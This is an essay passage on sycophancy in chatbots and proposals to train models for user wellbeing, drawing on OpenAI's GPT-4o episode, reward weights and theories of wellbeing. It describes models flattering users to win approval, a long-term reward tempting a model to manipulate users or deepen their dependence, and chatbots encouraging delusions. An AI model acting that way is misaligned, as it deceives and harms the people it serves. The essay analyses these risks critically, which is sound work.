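### Rules against seeking engagement

Anthropic's 2026 constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is good for them. It says people should come back to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

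Such rules can change a model if developers build them into the rewards. A judge model given the rule could mark down the reply that praises the man for ignoring his sister, which would widen candour's lead in the main reward. In the earlier table, if the main reward for flattery fell from 5 to 2, the thumbs would need a weight of 0.5 before flattery won. But OpenAI already had a rule in place when the GPT-4o case happened, and it concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests. It now tests for sycophancy when it reviews new models and says it will treat personality problems as a reason to stop a release.

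The judge can make the same mistake as the users, and flattery in academic language may well fool it too. But unlike the man, it would have no personal stake in being told that he was right about his sister.

### Training for wellbeing instead

If approval is the wrong target, developers could try to train for wellbeing. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one opt-in mode trained this way. They define wellbeing as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, not just their mood. A woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, and somebody who enjoys smoking may wish they had never started.

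In the proposed mode, the user could ask the model to carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them as a coach would. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could always overrule it. Days or weeks later, developers would ask willing users how things had turned out. The developers could then favour conversations that led to less regret or more progress towards the user's goals.

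Anderson and colleagues name two existing questionnaires for measuring wellbeing in studies. In the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to ideal. The PERMA Profiler measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Whether these questionnaires would give forced bliss a high score depends partly on what wellbeing is, and philosophers usually group their answers to that question into three theories.

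According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain affect how good a life is, so Anna's life with the device switched on is about as good as a life can be, even though she refused the device. A system trained on a hedonist measure would have the same goal as the original happiness maximizer.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Anna wanted to be left alone, so forced bliss is bad for her. But the device might also change what she wants. If she now wants only for the pleasure to continue, her present desires are completely satisfied, and her life is going very well according to a theory that counts only present desires. To avoid this conclusion, a desire theory has to give weight to what she wanted before anybody interfered, or discount desires that the device produced.

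According to objective list theories, things such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and control over one's own life are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Pleasure is usually on the list too. Anna would have a lot of pleasure but almost nothing else on the list, so on most versions her life would be going badly.

Anderson and colleagues deliberately avoid committing to any of these theories, but their definition is closest to a list theory. Someone who lies in bed feeling wonderful while nurses look after her is hardly functioning, so forced bliss should score badly under their definition.

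The questionnaires are less reliable than the definition, because the person whose wellbeing is being measured fills them in. If Anna can still answer, she may strongly agree with all five statements on the Satisfaction with Life Scale and get 35, the highest possible score. The PERMA Profiler's questions cover much of what an objective list would include, but Anna still rates herself. Suppose that a better life would score 8 in all five areas. If Anna accurately reports 10 for positive emotion and 0 for the other four areas, her average is 2. If her joy leads her to give the other four areas 9, her life with the electrodes averages 9.2, which is higher than the better life's 8.

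Regret has the same problem, since someone in permanent bliss is unlikely to regret anything. So does OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer before asking users helps against flattery, because the pleasure fades while the harm remains, but it doesn't help if the pleasure is permanent.

Anderson and colleagues would use follow-up answers as training signals only after researchers have validated them, and they don't propose training a model to maximize either questionnaire. They also want explicit limits on manipulation. Those limits, together with the user's freedom to opt out, do more to rule out forced bliss than the measure does.

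The proposal has a drawback that I think deserves more attention. Rewarding a model for how satisfied users are next month gives it a reason to change their lives, which a reward for the current reply does not. The easiest way to increase their satisfaction might be to lower their expectations or make them more dependent on the model. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves, although their attempts at such training, with up to ten steps, were too unstable to test this. A long-term reward therefore needs a better measure than a short-term one.

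The developer could improve the follow-up by asking each user beforehand what she hopes her life will be like in a year, then checking that description as well as her mood. A bliss device would then do badly unless she had asked for it. But people change their minds for good reasons, and a woman who decides against becoming a lawyer should not count as a failure. The developer could let her revise her goals but look closely at revisions that the model had encouraged.

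### Where the likeness ends

ChatGPT's users choose to ask it about their relationships, and they can stop or ask somebody else. This freedom protects them less if they can't recognise flattery, or if they come to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. But they still have far more control than someone forced into bliss by electrodes in her brain would have.

The measured effects are also modest, even after three weeks of deliberate flattery. Some cases have been much worse, including users whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, but even those don't resemble lasting pleasure.

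Finally, OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day, and it knew to do so partly because of user feedback. People in permanent bliss would not complain about the system that put them there. Feedback on the April update was already misleading in the small trial, where people liked the new model. A change that satisfied everyone completely would look like an even greater success.
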